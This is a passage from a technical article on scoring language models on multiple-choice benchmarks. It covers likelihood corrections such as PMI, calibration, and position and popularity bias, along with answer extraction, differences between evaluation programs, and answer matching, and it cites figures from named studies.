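This holds as long as no option is the beginning of another. If the leftover probability is also smaller than the gap between the top two options, competition can't have changed the answer. Suppose "whirlpool bath" has a probability of 0.55 and "puddle" has 0.35, which leaves 0.10. Even if all of that belonged to synonyms of "puddle", "puddle" and its synonyms would total only 0.45, which is still less than 0.55.

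For the grease-fire question, the bound doesn't show whether competition or the model's poor understanding of fires decided the answer. The four options have a total probability of about 0.09, so the gap between water and the lid is less than 0.09, while everything else has a probability of about 0.91.

Wiegreffe and colleagues then measured this leftover for six models on OpenBookQA, CommonsenseQA and part of MMLU. OPT 30B and two versions of GPT-3, curie and davinci, were base models. Google's FLAN-T5 and OpenAI's davinci-instruct-beta and text-davinci-003 had further training to follow instructions. The prompts omitted the options, listed them as text or listed them with letters.

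With lettered options and one worked example, every model put nearly all its probability on the options. With two examples, competition could have affected at most 5% of the instruction-tuned models' answers. But accuracy didn't always rise with the probability on the options. FLAN-T5 and text-davinci-003 did well only when the prompt listed the options, davinci's accuracy hardly changed, and OPT 30B and curie did best when the prompt left the options out, which is when competition could have affected the most answers. On MMLU, the correlation between accuracy and the probability on the options was 1.00 for FLAN-T5 and −0.84 for both OPT 30B and curie.

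A lettered prompt also tests symbol binding, so this isn't a clean test of competition alone. But it does show that putting more probability on the options doesn't guarantee better answers. A further experiment suggests this is because models can tell which texts are eligible from the list of options alone, and use the question to choose among them. Showing models the MMLU options without the question raised the total probability on those options from 0% to 67% on average. Adding the question raised it by only about 3 more points but raised accuracy by about 12 points.

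In these experiments, PMI scoring always improved accuracy when the prompt hid the options. When the prompt showed them, it generally lowered the accuracy of the two strongest models, FLAN-T5 and text-davinci-003. Wiegreffe and colleagues therefore recommend hidden options with a prior correction for base models, and lettered options with no correction for instruction-tuned models. Their advice for base models suits the older ones they tested better than recent ones, many of which handle lettered options well.

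PMI scoring reduces competition between wordings, but they also point out that it penalizes an option that is the right answer to many questions. Such an option has a high probability after "Answer:" alone, and the subtraction lowers its score. "Water" answers many science questions, so it needs stronger support from each of them than a rarer word does.

### Correcting some tasks, or correcting in part

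OpenAI used a form of PMI scoring before Holtzman and colleagues gave their explanation. According to *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3, the company applied it only to the datasets where it improved results on development questions, which were ARC, OpenBookQA and RACE (a set of English reading exams). The neutral prompt was "Answer:" or "A:".

Later developers have also applied the correction selectively. In its comparisons with other models, *The Falcon Series of Open Language Models* (2023) reports the correction only for OpenBookQA. *Dual-objective Language Models* (2025) applies it to ARC-Challenge, CommonsenseQA and OpenBookQA, as OLMES does. The paper's text describes dividing one log-likelihood by the other, but its formula correctly takes the logarithm of a ratio of probabilities. In the grease-fire example, following the text would give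 0.44 for water and 0.47 for the lid. Because a lower ratio is better here, water would win again.

An evaluator can also subtract only part of the preference. Kumar (2022), in *Answer-level Calibration for Free-form Multiple Choice Question Answering*, multiplies the baseline by a weight *g* between zero and one:

$$\text{score} = \log P(y \mid x) - g \cdot \log P(y \mid x_0)$$

The method computes *g* separately for each question by comparing the model's next-token probabilities after the question with those after the neutral prompt. If the two sets are identical, meaning the question made no difference, *g* is one and every option scores zero. If they don't overlap at all, *g* is zero and the raw scores don't change. In the grease-fire example, the lid scores higher than water only when *g* is above about 0.49.

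Kumar's results with GPT-2 XL show what full subtraction can cost. Accuracy in percent:

| Score | CommonsenseQA | PIQA |
|---|---|---|
| Raw | 37.2 | 70.7 |
| Token-normalized | 33.8 | 71.3 |
| Full subtraction (PMI) | 47.9 | 60.0 |
| Partial subtraction, first measure of overlap | 46.2 | 71.6 |
| Partial subtraction, second measure of overlap | 49.7 | 70.8 |

Partial subtraction keeps most or all of the gain on CommonsenseQA and avoids the loss on PIQA. It also makes the model's choice depend less on answer length. With the raw score, GPT-2 XL chose the correct CommonsenseQA option 52% of the time when it was the shortest and 25% of the time when it was the longest. These figures were 18% and 55% with token normalization, 31% and 57% with full subtraction, and 39% and 50% with the second version of partial subtraction.

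Kumar's weight needs no answer key, whereas *Multilinguality as Sense Adaptation* (2026) chose its weights by accuracy. For each language and task, it tried all 121 combinations of eleven subtraction strengths and eleven length bonuses, and kept the pair that did best on validation questions. With that many combinations, the winning pair could easily owe some of its accuracy to luck. The search covered only the paper's own models. If one model has tuned weights and its rival does not, some of the difference in their scores may come from the tuning.

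### Calibrating with an empty input

Many tests use the same few labels for every question, such as "positive" and "negative" for film reviews. Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021), in *Calibrate Before Use*, studied GPT-3 and GPT-2 on such tasks with worked examples in the prompt. These examples can make a model strongly prefer certain labels. In one test, the 2.7-billion-parameter GPT-3 reached 88.5% accuracy with a prompt containing one negative and one positive review. Swapping the two reviews reduced accuracy to 51.3%, close to guessing.

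"Calibrate Before Use" finds that GPT-3 favours labels that are frequent in the prompt's examples, labels that come near the end of the prompt, and words that are common in its training data. After three positive examples and a final negative one, it labelled nearly 90% of reviews negative. On DBPedia, a balanced test with 14 topics, it chose "book" 11 times as often as "artist".

Contextual calibration measures these preferences together by keeping the prompt's examples and replacing the text to classify with an empty input such as "N/A". With one prompt, GPT-3 gave "N/A" a 61.8% probability of being positive, when an unbiased model would have given 50%. The method divides each label's probability by its probability for the empty input, so with this prompt "Positive" is chosen only if its original probability is above 61.8%. A review that got 0.58 for "Positive" and 0.42 for "Negative" would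 change to "Negative", because 0.58 / 0.618 = 0.94 and 0.42 / 0.382 = 1.10.

Dividing probabilities is equivalent to subtracting their logarithms, so for one-token labels this is PMI scoring with the worked examples left in the neutral prompt. The baseline therefore includes the preferences that the examples create.

The gains from calibration can reverse a ranking. On DBPedia, which tests topic recognition, with no examples in the prompt, the 2.7-billion-parameter GPT-3 scored 36.0% and the 175-billion-parameter version scored 22.0%. After calibration, the small model scored 38.7% and the large one 59.7%. The large model's gain of 37.7 points is bigger than the maximum of 30.0 that the paper's abstract reports.

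Calibration also made some results less dependent on the choice of examples. On AGNews, a test with four news topics, the large model's average accuracy with four examples rose from 61.0% to 85.9%, and the standard deviation across sets of examples fell from 10.9 points to 1.3. Calibration had little effect when there was little to correct. On film reviews, the same model's accuracy with eight examples went from 95.6% to 95.3%.

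The choice of empty input affects accuracy. In a one-example test on film reviews, accuracy was 66.5% without calibration, 69.1% with "the" as the input and 79.4% with "the man". Zhao and colleagues averaged over "N/A", a mask symbol and an empty string because that combination did best on AGNews.

No input is neutral for every task. *Batch Calibration* (2023) gives the example of a task that asks whether a sentence contains the answer to a question. If both fields contain "N/A", the model may favour "entailment" because the two texts match. Calibration then subtracts a preference that the dummy input created, which pushes the real answers away from "entailment".

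### Separating the letter from the answer

For lettered questions, an evaluator can measure the preference without a dummy question by moving the options. Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors*, tested 20 models on MMLU, ARC-Challenge and CommonsenseQA. On 1,000 MMLU questions with the correct answers spread evenly over the letters, LLaMA-30B chose A 34.6% of the time and D 15.8%. It scored lower than OpenAI's gpt-3.5-turbo with the options in their original order (53.1% against 67.2%), but higher when every correct answer was at A (68.2% against 65.3%).

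A model that prefers one answer position may be responding to the option's letter or to its place in the list. To separate the two, Zheng and colleagues shuffled the letters in one test and removed them in another. They calculated the model's success rate for each position of the correct answer, then took the standard deviation of those rates. For gpt-3.5-turbo on MMLU, it was 5.5 points normally, 5.1 with shuffled letters and 1.0 without letters, which suggests the letters are the main cause. But removing the letters also changes the task, because the model then has to give the text of an option. Several models, including LLaMA-30B and Falcon-40B, also kept a marked preference without letters, so place in the list matters too.

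Simple instructions had little effect. For gpt-3.5-turbo, the figure rose slightly to 6.1 when the prompt included a warning that the options were in random order, and fell only to 4.5 when the model reasoned before answering.

Averaging over option orders works better. The evaluator asks the question several times with the option texts in different orders and averages the probability that each text receives. With four options, four of the 24 possible orders are enough to put each text under each letter once. The orders 1-2-3-4, 2-3-4-1, 3-4-1-2 and 4-1-2-3 do this.

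An invented case with two options shows what the averaging removes. The model gives the letter A a probability of 0.70 when the correct answer is at A, and 0.60 when it is at B. The log-odds of A are the logarithm of its probability divided by that of B:

| Correct answer | Probability of A | Log-odds of A | Position preference | Content preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| at A | 0.70 | 0.847 | 0.626 | +0.221 |
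| at B | 0.60 | 0.405 | 0.626 | −0.221 |

The position preference is the average of the two log-odds, and the content preference is half the difference between them. The model chooses A both times, so an evaluator who asks only once will mark it right or wrong depending on the order. Without the position preference, the model slightly favours the correct answer, giving it a probability of 0.555 in either order. Averaging the correct answer's two probabilities directly gives (0.70 + 0.40) / 2 = 0.55. The two calculations always pick the same answer when there are two options, but they can differ when there are more.

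This takes two runs per question for two options and four runs for four. PriDe reduces the cost by assuming that a model's position preference is much the same on every question. In logarithms, it treats the observed probability of a letter as a sum:

$$\log P_{\text{observed}}(\text{letter}) = \log P_{\text{prior}}(\text{letter}) + \log P_{\text{content}}(\text{text}) + \text{constant}$$

Over the four orders, each letter is paired once with each text. The content terms therefore add up to the same amount for every letter, so any difference between the letters' averages comes from the prior. PriDe computes the prior on a small sample of questions, averages the results, and divides each letter's probability on the remaining questions by that letter's average prior. In the two-option case, the prior is 0.652 for A and 0.348 for B, so on later questions A needs a probability above 0.652 to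 be chosen.

With a sample of 5%, a four-option test takes 0.05 × 4 + 0.95 = 1.15 runs per question instead of four. The method needs no answer key. Zheng and colleagues report that it removes more bias than averaging does for the same small amount of computation, and usually improves accuracy. It mostly changes answers in which the model had little confidence. A prior from one subject also worked for another, with a slight loss of accuracy when the subjects were very different.

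The prior doesn't transfer so easily between models or prompts. Zheng and colleagues found no consistent pattern in which letters models of the same family favoured, and worked examples could change a model's favoured letter. Compressing a model can also change its position preference. The evaluator should therefore re-estimate the prior for every model, version and prompt.

Before correcting for a preferred answer, evaluators can measure how often the order of the options decides the answer. *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models* (2026) asks models which of two sentences follows standard grammar, presents each pair in both orders, and reports the share of pairs on which the model picks the same sentence both times. It compares this method with direct sentence probabilities only for models that are consistent on more than 60% of pairs. This threshold is low, since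 random answers would be consistent about half the time, but it excludes a model that always answers A, whose consistency is zero. The study also reports accuracy on the consistent pairs alone. Those pairs are probably easier for the model, so this figure can't be used as a measure of accuracy on the whole test.

### When the preference is worth keeping

If a test's writers place the correct answers at random, an answer's letter gives no information about whether it is correct. Any preference for a position is then an error, and an evaluator who wants to measure knowledge should remove it.

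A preference for certain option texts is different, because it can reflect knowledge that the question requires. Suppose a question describes symptoms that occur in 80% of patients with a rare disease and 40% of patients with a common one, and that the common disease has 20 times as many patients. Given these symptoms, the common disease is ten times as likely as the rare one. PMI scoring would pick the rare disease even with perfect probabilities, because subtracting the baseline removes the information about how common each disease is and leaves only how well the symptoms fit. In practice, a language model's baseline mixes how common a disease is with how often people write about it, and a single subtraction can't remove one without the other.

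Abdallah, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options*, studied this kind of preference in questions whose answers are mostly names. They had GPT-4o write 20 wrong answers to each of 12,210 questions and rated the popularity of every answer by its Wikipedia page views. A program then built six versions of each question with different wrong options, and they ran 22 open models on all of them. Some of the accuracies on MuSiQue, a set of questions that require several facts, in percent:

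| Model | Random wrong options | All wrong options more popular than the correct one | All wrong options less popular |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 44.9 | 45.5 | 44.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 41.0 | 42.0 | 41.8 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 29.3 | 33.6 | 31.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 65.1 | 58.7 | 67.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 62.8 | 55.4 | 64.6 |

Abdallah and colleagues conclude that models systematically choose popular wrong answers over less popular correct ones. Their main evidence comes from a version of the questions in which every wrong option is more popular than the correct one. In that version, answering correctly has a strong negative correlation with choosing a popular option, averaging −0.86 for the open models on MuSiQue. But any wrong answer there is also a more popular one, so even random guessing would produce a negative correlation.

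Accuracy is a better guide. The open models in the table do no worse with popular wrong options than with random ones, perhaps because some famous names are easy to rule out. The two closed models lose about seven points, which is good evidence of an effect. All three open models lose three to six points in another version, where the wrong options are one very popular answer and two moderately popular ones. The version with less popular wrong options is a weak control, because the program used random options whenever it couldn't find three that were less popular than the correct answer. That probably happened often on MuSiQue, where half the correct answers have a popularity of about 0.1 or less on a scale from zero to one.

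Abdallah and colleagues found the same pattern with letter scoring and full-text scoring. For Llama 3 8B, replacing random wrong options with popular ones moved the correlation from −0.21 to −0.87 when they scored letters, and from −0.23 to −0.85 when they scored full texts. The design forces much of this change under either rule, so the agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. Still, there is no sign that switching rules removes the preference. PriDe changed the accuracy of four models by 1.5 points or less, as expected of a method that corrects for letters.

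Abdallah and colleagues also propose a correction, PopDebias, which lowers the probabilities of popular options. When all the wrong options were more popular than the correct one, it raised accuracy by an average of 27.6 points across eight models. But a program that always picked the least popular option would score 100% on those items without reading the questions. The gain therefore shows that the correction fits the test's design, but shows little about whether the models knew the answers. PopDebias adjusts its strength to each question and did no harm when the correct answer was the popular one, but it learns how to adjust from a labelled sample of the same data.

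A drop in accuracy doesn't always mean that a correction has failed. Kumar argues that popular datasets reward models for using clues that have nothing to do with the question. If PIQA's correct answers are more natural English than the wrong ones, the raw score of 70.7% overstates GPT-2 XL's knowledge of the physical world, and the lower PMI score may be a better measure of it. On HellaSwag, by contrast, judging which ending is natural is a large part of the task.

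The model's accuracy when given only the neutral prompt helps identify such cases, and measuring it requires no extra model runs because PMI scoring already uses those probabilities. If this accuracy is far above guessing, the evaluator should read some of the questions that the model gets right without seeing them, and decide whether the clue is part of the skill the test is meant to measure. The evaluator should make this decision before comparing models, and report both the raw and corrected scores.

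## Scoring the answer the model writes

An evaluator who scores the model's written reply doesn't need to correct its probabilities for length or prior preference, but must decide how the model produces the reply and how to identify the chosen answer in it. These decisions can also move a score by several points and change which model ranks first.

### From prompt to score

The prompt usually lists the options with letters and specifies the form of the answer, such as a single letter, or reasoning followed by the choice on the last line. *BenchMarker* (2026), a toolkit for finding flaws in multiple-choice tests, asked ten models for a structured response containing the selected choice, because earlier work had found first-token scoring brittle.

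The decoding settings control how the program picks each token. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable one. Sampling draws a token at random according to the probabilities, which the evaluator can sharpen or flatten with a setting called temperature. For a temperature *T*, the program raises each probability to the power 1/*T* and rescales the results to add up to one. If two tokens have probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, a temperature of 1 leaves them unchanged, while 0.5 changes them to 0.69 and 0.31. As the temperature approaches zero, sampling becomes greedy decoding.

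The evaluator also sets a maximum length for the reply. A model that is still reasoning when it reaches the limit never gets to its answer. According to Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs many benchmarks, OpenAI's open model gpt-oss 120B needs more than 32,000 tokens for a proper test on GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 difficult science questions.

A rule or another model extracts the choice from the written answer. Some replies contain no choice, because the model refused, reached its length limit or rejected all the options, and the evaluator has to decide how to count them. Suppose a model answers 900 of 1,000 four-option questions, gets 630 of them right, and gives no usable answer to the other 100. Its score is 63.0% if missing answers count as wrong, 70.0% if the evaluator leaves those questions out, and 65.5% if each one earns a quarter of a point, the expected score of a random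 guess. A second model that answers everything and gets 660 right scores 66.0% in all three cases, so it ranks above the first model unless the evaluator leaves out the unanswered questions.

Counting missing answers as wrong suits a test of usefulness, since a user who gets no answer gains nothing, but it is less suitable for measuring knowledge. Excluding unanswered questions has a worse flaw, because a model could raise its score by refusing hard questions. Evaluators should therefore report the number of missing answers beside the score, with refusals counted separately from formatting failures.

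### Finding the choice in the reply

Suppose the grease-fire question now has lettered options: A is water, B is a metal lid, C is a wet T-shirt and D is a large electric fan. The model writes, "A common mistake is to pour water on the flames. Cover the pan with a metal lid and turn off the heat."

| Extraction rule | Choice found | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The whole reply must be one letter | none | no valid answer |
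| The first capital A, B, C or D standing alone is the choice | A | wrong |
| A second model reads the reply and names the option it supports | B | correct |

The looser pattern does more harm here than the strict rule. It matches the article "A" as if it were a choice and records an ordinary wrong answer, so the evaluator sees no sign of a problem in the results. The strict rule records a missing answer, which the evaluator can check later. A pattern that looks for "the answer is" followed by a letter would avoid the false match but find no answer in the reply.

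A model-based extractor can also assign the tested model an option it never chose. If the reply had recommended a damp towel, the extractor might have matched it to the wet T-shirt. If the reply had only said to cut off the oxygen, the extractor might have inferred that a lid does this and given the tested model credit for the extractor's own knowledge. An extractor therefore needs a "none of these" option, and people need to check a sample of its decisions.

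In *Right Answer, Wrong Score*, Molfese, Moroni and colleagues (2025) compared extraction methods with human labels. They tested eight models of 1 to 8 billion parameters with four prompts, and extracted the answers both with 18 text patterns and with xFinder, a language model trained for the task. On OpenBookQA without worked examples, Qwen2.5-7B scored 77.0% with the patterns and ranked fourth. With xFinder it had 41 more of the 500 answers marked correct, which raised its score to 85.2% and ranked it first.

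Molfese and colleagues conclude that traditional extraction rules often underestimate models, while model-based extractors make systematic errors of their own. They also report that strict format instructions make the answer easier to extract but can prevent the model from reasoning in free text before it chooses.

### First tokens and written answers

In *Look at the Text*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2024) tested how well first-token scoring predicts what a model writes. They ran four instruction-tuned models from 2023 and early 2024 on MMLU, with no worked examples and a prompt that asked for only a single letter. The mismatch rate is the share of questions on which the most probable letter at the first token differs from the choice in the model's written answer.

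| Model | First token, % correct | Written answer, % correct | Mismatch rate, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | 30.2 | 50.8 | 56.8 |
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 34.9 | 43.1 | 51.4 |
| Llama 2 13B Chat | 40.2 | 47.6 | 35.3 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct v0.2 | 53.2 | 53.6 | 10.2 |

Gemma ranks last with first-token scoring but second with written answers, ahead of both Llama models. Gemma and Mistral seem to differ mainly in how they begin a reply. Mistral usually starts with the letter, as instructed, whereas Gemma tends to repeat "Answer:" first and the Llama models start with a space. First-token scoring therefore compares letter probabilities at a position where Gemma is unlikely to write a letter.

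Part of the mismatch thus comes from reading the wrong token position. Wang and colleagues also tried reading the second token for Llama 2 and the third for Gemma. The resulting answers were slightly more stable, but still less stable than the written ones.

Stability was measured by reordering the options several times and calculating the entropy of the model's answers, which is zero if it chooses the same option each time and rises as its choices spread out. Gemma's entropy was 0.87 with first-token scoring and 0.56 with written answers. For Llama 2 7B, the figures were 1.04 and 0.68, and for Mistral both were 0.52. Typing errors and swapped words in the question produced the same pattern. On Gemma and Llama 2 7B, written answers also showed less position preference than first-token scores corrected with PriDe. A prior correction can remove a constant preference for a letter, but it can't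 make the first token match the answer the model later writes.

These results depend on the extractor, so Wang and colleagues trained one on 2,000 hand-labelled replies from Llama 2 and Mistral. It was right at least 99.3% of the time on test replies, including replies from Gemma, which it had not been trained on. A much smaller extractor, trained on replies to opinion questions, was right on only 78.6% of Gemma's replies to ordinary MMLU questions. Evaluators who reuse an extractor on a new model or a new kind of question should test it again.

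Refusals complicate the evidence on stability. Llama 2 7B Chat refused all 895 questions in MMLU's section on moral scenarios, apparently for safety reasons. Its measured position preference there was zero because it never chose a letter. First-token scoring still returned a letter for every question. If the model's overall score of 43.1% counted refusals as wrong, leaving this section out would raise it to 46.0%.

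*Beyond Probabilities* (Lyu, Wu and Aji, 2024) reports a similar comparison that included base models. It tested ten models from the LLaMA, Vicuna and Mistral families, all from 2023, in three ways: reading the probabilities of the option letters, scoring the options as full sequences, and letting the model write its answer. The agreement column gives the share of MMLU questions on which the letter chosen by probability matched the written answer.

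| Model | Written, % correct | Letters, % correct | Option sequences, % correct | Letter agrees with written answer, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 52.8 | 38.5 | 59.7 | 43.5 |
| LLaMA 2 13B | 41.7 | 44.6 | 52.3 | 59.1 |
| LLaMA 2 7B | 32.6 | 31.8 | 41.6 | 69.3 |
| LLaMA 2 70B Chat | 55.5 | 56.6 | 61.2 | 84.5 |

Mistral 7B leads LLaMA 2 13B by 11.1 points when scored on the answers it writes, but trails it by 6.1 when scored on the probabilities of the answer letters. Mistral's letter score looks too low, because Biderman and colleagues got 58.6% for the same model with letters and no worked examples, which is 20 points higher. Lyu and colleagues ended their letter prompt with "The correct answer is", and a model may well continue that with "option" or a bracket instead of a letter. The ranking does reverse with these prompts, but that may have more to do with the ending of the letter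 prompt than with any general difference between scoring probabilities and scoring written answers.

LLaMA 2 7B's letter score and written score are less than a point apart, yet the two methods choose different options on 31% of the questions. The scores are close because the disagreements that helped one method nearly balanced those that helped the other. An evaluator who only wants an overall score could use either method here, but the two methods give rather different lists of which questions the model can answer.

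Agreement also depended on the test. Letters and written answers agreed 56% to 93% of the time on Belebele, a reading test in which the passage contains the answer, and 25% to 85% of the time on MMLU. The lowest MMLU figure, for the original LLaMA 7B, is about how often two unrelated guesses among four options would agree.

*Scoring the Wrong Question* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the problem persists with Qwen3, a newer model family. Each prompt quotes a reading question that ends with an instruction to answer A, B, C or D. It then asks how many of 100 readers would get the question right and allows five numbers, from 10 to 90. On 118 of 120 such prompts, Qwen3-4B's most probable first token was a letter, because the model began by answering the quoted question.

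In one case, the model gave the letter A a probability of almost exactly one and the five permitted numbers a combined probability of about five trillionths. The scoring program rescaled the five numbers' probabilities to add up to one, which produced a forecast that looked normal. The model's full reply was the letter A followed by the number 50 on the next line, so anyone reading it would have seen both the misunderstanding and the forecast.

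Guo and colleagues measured how well the forecasts separated passages that a reader model answered correctly from ones it got wrong, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The average for three Qwen3 models was 0.493. When the program supplied the opening words of the reply, "Out of 100 such readers, about", the average rose to 0.615. The forecasts were still weak, but their score was no longer an artifact of where the program read them.

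The same fault could affect model-based grading. Guo and colleagues found that 27 of 131 grader configurations in OpenCompass, a widely used evaluation program, show the judge a question with lettered options and take the first A or B in its reply as the verdict. If the judge starts by answering the question, the program records that answer as a grade.

### Differences between evaluation programs

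Some evidence about evaluation programs seems to concern written answers but doesn't. Pimentel, Christophe and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Metrics*, compared OpenCompass with the EleutherAI harness and reported that accuracy varied by up to 26% between methods. Both programs read token probabilities in this test. The 26% is a gap of 25.7 percentage points for a single model, Llama 2 70B, on MedQA, a set of questions from medical licensing exams. Some of the results, in percent:

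| Benchmark and model | OpenCompass | Harness, raw score | Harness, token-normalized | Harness, byte-normalized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA, Llama 2 70B | 25.1 | 50.8 | 47.1 | 47.0 |
| MedQA, Mistral 7B | 24.0 | 42.9 | 39.8 | 38.3 |
| OpenBookQA, Llama 2 70B | 61.2 | 65.4 | 63.6 | 60.6 |
| OpenBookQA, Mistral 7B | 64.6 | 54.0 | 56.2 | 57.0 |
| HellaSwag, Llama 2 70B | 82.3 | 64.8 | 82.8 | 83.8 |

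With OpenCompass, all four models in the study scored between 22.9% and 25.1% on MedQA but between 43% and 67% on MMLU. The uniformly low MedQA scores suggest a problem with how that test was set up. The next largest gap is 19.8 points, between the harness's own raw and byte-normalized scores for Mistral 7B on HellaSwag.

OpenCompass most likely scored whole endings on HellaSwag, although Pimentel and colleagues describe it as comparing the letters of the options. For all four models, its HellaSwag score is within 1.1 points of the token-normalized one. The paper also mentions that OpenCompass uses perplexity, which is the exponential of minus the average log-probability per token and so ranks options exactly as a token-normalized score does.

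The paper also says that Llama 2 70B came first on every benchmark under every method, but its table shows Mistral 7B ahead by 3.4 points on OpenBookQA with OpenCompass. With the harness's raw score, Mistral 7B trails by 11.4 points. A 3.4-point lead on 500 questions could be luck, but a swing of almost 15 points is much harder to explain that way.

HELM's 2024 retest of MMLU scored written answers because some APIs returned no token probabilities. Mai and Liang also objected that developers compared scores obtained with different procedures. Google had compared a score of 90.0% for Gemini Ultra, obtained by having the model reason before answering, with a GPT-4 score from the ordinary five-example prompt. Gemini Ultra scored 83.7% with the ordinary prompt. For the smaller Gemini Pro, Google reported 71.8%, HELM measured 70.0%, and an earlier outside test had found 65.2%.

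The differences between HELM's results and the published ones were large enough to change the order of several pairs:

| Model | Published by developer, % | HELM, % |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 2.1 | 78.5 | 73.5 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 77.6 | 77.8 |
| Mistral 7B v0.1 | 60.1 | 56.6 |
| Phi-2 | 56.7 | 58.4 |

Claude 2.1 goes from 0.9 points ahead of Mixtral 8x22B to 4.3 points behind. Some of that change may be due to the prompt, since Mai and Liang had to alter their standard text to fit the conversational format that Anthropic's API required for Claude 2. That requirement doesn't explain the reversal between Mistral and Phi-2, because both are open models that received the same prompt.

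### Prompts and sampling on GPQA

Programs that all rely on written answers can still differ in everything else. Epoch AI compared how four of them run GPQA-Diamond:

| Program | Tells the model to think step by step | Form of the final answer | Default temperature |
|---|---|---|---|
| EleutherAI harness | yes | not specified | 0 |
| OpenAI's simple-evals | yes | last line with "Answer:" and a letter | 0.5 |
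| OpenAI's code for gpt-oss | no | one of the four letters | 1.0 |
| Groq's openbench | no | last line with "Answer:" and a letter | 0.5 |

simple-evals and openbench also add a short system message for some or all models. Epoch AI then ran gpt-oss, set to reason at length, with different prompts and temperatures. The average scores ranged from 74% to 80%. With only 198 questions, each score has a standard error of about three points, so a difference of that size could easily be chance, and repeated runs of a single program varied about as much. For a model that reasons at length anyway, the wording of the prompt seems to matter little on a test this simple. Epoch AI notes that this was not always true of earlier models.

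Sampling adds noise of its own. A model that always got 120 of the 198 questions right, always got 20 wrong, and had an even chance on the other 58 would have an expected score of 75.3%, and a single run would typically miss that figure by about 1.9 points. Averaging four runs would halve the error, and averaging 16 would reduce it to about half a point. Epoch AI says that evaluators usually run this benchmark between 8 and 32 times. More runs don't reduce the error that comes from having so few questions, which is about 2.4 points in this example.

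The choice of company hosting an open model affected scores more than the prompt did. When Epoch AI ran the same models through different hosts, each model's score varied by host. Some hosts returned errors, empty replies or replies cut off before the stated limit. One host never received the setting that controls how long gpt-oss reasons, so all three levels gave the same result. To expose these faults, the test counted errors as wrong answers after three retries. For the scores it publishes, Epoch AI reruns failed requests until almost none remain, because server failures would otherwise lower a model's score.

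### Reasoning before the answer

Because of these sources of variation, some evaluators prefer to keep scoring probabilities. Raimondi, Pivi and colleagues (2026) argue for this in *The CompMath-MCQ Dataset*, which presents 1,500 new three-option questions on graduate-level computational mathematics. They cite two familiar advantages of likelihood scoring, that it needs no extraction rule and no sampling. They add that the order and wording of the options can sway a written answer, and that comparing likelihoods reduces this effect.

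A structured reply makes the answer much easier to extract. Greedy decoding also avoids sampling, but it puts models whose developers recommend a higher temperature at some disadvantage. Likelihood scoring avoids the effects of option order only when the prompt doesn't list the options. When it does, first-token scores often depend on the order more than written answers do.

The strongest reason to let the model write is that many questions need working. Let *r* stand for any reasoning the model might write after a prompt *x*, and *y* for its final choice. The probability that it ends up choosing *y* is

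$$P(\text{final choice } y \mid x) = \sum_{r} P(r \mid x)\, P(y \mid x, r)$$

Likelihood scoring covers only the case where *r* is empty. Suppose a model has to find the gradient of a function and, straight after the question, gives the correct option a probability of 0.30 and a wrong one 0.45. Likelihood scoring marks it wrong. If the model reaches the correct option 85% of the time when it writes out the derivatives first, the likelihood result is a poor guide to how it would perform in use.

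In Google's results, Gemini Ultra scored 6.3 points higher with the reasoning method, which gives a rough idea of the size of the effect. Some of that gain may not come from reasoning, because the method also changed how the final answer was chosen. The effect should be larger for calculation than for recalling a fact, and larger for models trained to reason at length.

An evaluator can combine the two approaches by having the model write its reasoning, adding a phrase such as "The answer is", and comparing the probabilities of the answer letters at that point. This lets the model use its reasoning to choose an answer, and the evaluator needs no rule for extracting that answer from the text. The result still depends on the sampled reasoning, and the method requires an API that returns probabilities.

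*CompMath-MCQ* reports open and closed models in one table but scores them differently. Raimondi and colleagues scored open models by length-normalized likelihood. They couldn't get probabilities from the closed models, so they had those models write a number inside a tag and counted any reply in another format as wrong. Qwen3-Coder 30B scored 89.4% by the first method, while Gemini 3 Flash scored 86.5% and GPT-5 90.6% by the second. The closed models also saw all three options together, and some may have done hidden reasoning before answering, which the open models had no chance to do. These differences could favour either side, so a gap of one to three points between an open and a closed model doesn't show which is better at mathematics.

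### Matching free answers to a reference

A model that writes its answer can still use the options as clues. In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen3-4B to pick the correct option without seeing the question. It got 39% on MMLU, where guessing gives 25%, and 41% on MMLU-Pro, a harder version with ten options, where guessing gives 10%. GPT-4 Turbo wrote many of MMLU-Pro's extra wrong options, which may have made the right one easier to spot. Without this training, the same model got only 23% on MMLU-Pro from the options alone, so an ordinary model may not use all the clues, especially when it can see the question.

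Chandak and colleagues propose an alternative to multiple choice, answer matching, which hides the options. The model answers the question in its own words, and a second model, the matcher, decides whether that answer means the same as the reference answer. Evaluators originally turned to multiple choice because this equivalence is difficult to judge. Chandak and colleagues argue that recent language models now judge it well enough, and that the method would have looked much less convincing two years earlier.

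Answer matching differs from the common practice of asking a strong model to judge a reply without a reference. Such a judge has to know the right answer, whereas a matcher only has to recognise it. To compare the two, Chandak and colleagues graded replies by Qwen2.5-7B to the hardest level of MATH, a set of competition problems whose answers a program can verify. They measured agreement with the program's verdicts using Scott's π:

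$$\pi = \frac{\text{observed agreement} - \text{agreement expected by chance}}{1 - \text{agreement expected by chance}}$$

Suppose that 50 of a model's 100 free answers are correct, and that a multiple-choice test marks 70 of the same questions correct, wrongly crediting 25 and wrongly failing 5. The two sets of marks agree on 70 questions. Across both sets, 60% of the marks are "correct", so chance agreement is 0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52, and Scott's π is (0.70 − 0.52) / 0.48 = 0.375. The 70% agreement is therefore only 18 percentage points above chance.

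| Method on MATH | Scott's π |
|---|---|
| Multiple choice | 0.26 |
| DeepSeek-V3 as judge, no reference | 0.72 |
| Qwen3 1.7B as matcher | 0.97 |
| DeepSeek-V3 as matcher | 0.98 |

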